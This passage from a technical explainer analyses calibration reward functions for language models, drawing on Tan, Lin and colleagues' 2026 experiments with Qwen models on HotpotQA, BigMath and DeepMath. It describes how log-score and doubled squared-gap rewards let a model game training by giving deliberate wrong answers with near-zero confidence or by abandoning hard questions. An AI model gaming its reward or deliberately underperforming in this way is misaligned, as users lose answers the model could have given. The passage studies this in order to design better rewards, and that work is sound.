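The logarithmic score is another proper scoring rule. It adds log q to the reward for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one. The model still does best by stating its honest confidence in any given answer, but it can now gain by choosing a worse answer. If it gives an answer certain to be wrong and states a confidence of almost zero, its reward is almost 0. The table compares this reward with that of an honest attempt.

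| Chance of being right | Correctness minus squared gap | Correctness minus twice the squared gap | Correctness plus log score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

With the logarithmic score, a deliberate error earns a higher reward than an honest attempt whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%. Raising the reward for correctness shrinks this range but never removes it, because the penalty for a right answer is unlimited as the stated confidence approaches zero. The squared gap can't exceed 1, so a reward of 1 for correctness is enough to make honest attempts worthwhile. If the squared-gap penalty is doubled and the reward for correctness isn't raised, deliberate errors again earn more when the chance of being right is below 50%.

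Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, identify which rewards avoid this problem. The reward must make honest confidence the best choice, and it must give a right answer at least as much as a wrong one when stated confidence is close to zero. The ordinary squared gap just meets the second condition, since both answers earn 0 at zero confidence. The doubled version fails it, because a right answer at zero confidence earns −1 while a wrong one still earns 0.

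They also show that the reward used by Damani and colleagues is equivalent to a set of quizzes, one for each confidence target from 0 to 1, with lower targets given more weight. Stating 70% confidence is the same as answering every quiz with a target below 70% and abstaining on the rest.

Tan and colleagues then trained Qwen 2.5 3B with several of these rewards. The table shows its accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with some passages removed.

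| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus squared gap | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared gap | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Squared gap alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the squared gap was doubled, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions but more than half on hard ones, as expected if it stopped attempting questions it was likely to get wrong. It sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. When the reward covered only calibration, it attempted almost no questions.

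A reward that a model can game in theory doesn't always lead to gaming. The doubled squared gap hardly affected accuracy on BigMath, a set of maths problems, but accuracy fell to almost zero on DeepMath, a harder set. Tan and colleagues leave the reason for future work. The model may have started below the 50% line on so many DeepMath problems that it stopped trying to solve them before it could improve.

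A milder logarithmic score, with a weight of about 0.19, didn't noticeably reduce accuracy. With that weight, a deliberate error has a higher expected reward than the best guess only when that guess has less than about a 1.3% chance of being right. Limiting how close to 0 or 1 the stated confidence can go would remove even that incentive.

### Pushing confidence up or down

Rewards that are highest on average when a model states its confidence honestly can still differ in how much they penalize overconfidence and underconfidence. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. The table shows how much average reward the model loses by stating 50% or 90% instead, under three rewards that Tan and colleagues tested.

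| Reward | Loss from stating 50% | Loss from stating 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Overconfidence-4" | 0.024 | 0.018 |
| Correctness minus squared gap | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| "Brier-log hybrid" | 0.047 | 0.130 |

The hybrid reward is q for a right answer and q + log(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence, so overstating confidence lowers the expected reward much more than understating it does. A reward based only on correctness penalizes neither mistake.

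In the experiments, training on correctness alone left models the most overconfident, and stated confidence generally fell relative to accuracy as the penalty for overconfidence rose. The exception was Qwen 3 4B on DeepMath, where badly formatted answers distorted the results. The bias is relative, so a reward that favours underconfidence may simply make an overconfident model well calibrated, as the hybrid reward did on BigMath.

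Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy on easy DeepMath problems was also lower with the hybrid (33%) than with correctness alone (53%), even though the hybrid gives no incentive for deliberate errors.

### How abstaining compares with being wrong

These cases show that whether a model guesses depends on how the reward treats abstention, not only on the number of reward levels. The table shows when answering earns more on average than abstaining, ignoring the KL penalty. For the last two rewards, abstaining means saying "I don't know" with a confidence of 0.

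| Reward | Levels | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong | Answering pays when confidence is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary pass/fail | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | above 0 |
| Pass/fail for no false claims | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | never |
| Confidence target of 75% | 3 | 1 | 0 | −3 | above 75% |
| Correctness minus squared gap | Continuous | Up to 1 | 0 | Down to −1 | above 0 |
| Correctness minus twice the squared gap | Continuous | Up to 1 | 0 | Down to −2 | above 50% |

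The first two rewards both have two levels, but the first encourages guessing, while the second, the factuality reward, taught Qwen3-8B to decline questions. Shah and Zhou's double-or-nothing scheme also gets raters to skip by paying more for a skip than for an error. Scoring by the ordinary squared gap still makes every attempt worthwhile, but it gives users a confidence figure to help them decide whether to rely on the answer.

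The doubled squared gap works like a 50% confidence target, even if the designer didn't intend one. If users prefer no answer to one that is probably wrong, some of the "gaming" in Tan and colleagues' experiment is behavior those users would want. It becomes a failure when the model also gives up on questions it could have learned to answer.

Questions with no available answer need separate treatment. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model should say "not enough information" with full confidence or guess with near-zero confidence. If only the original answer counts as correct, a model that notices a missing passage gets no credit for saying so. A developer who removed the passage could instead count "not enough information" as correct.
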